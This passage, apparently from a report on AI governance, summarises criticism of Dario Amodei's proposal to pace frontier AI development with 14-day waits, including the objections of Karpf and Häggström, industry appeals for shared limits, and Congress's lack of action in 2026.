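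Others distrust the proposal for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. The waits would add at most 84 days over the six further generations of models he imagines.

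Other companies have made similar appeals. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and the main developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. But Congress passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Without a law, a developer that slows down has to trust its competitors to do the same.
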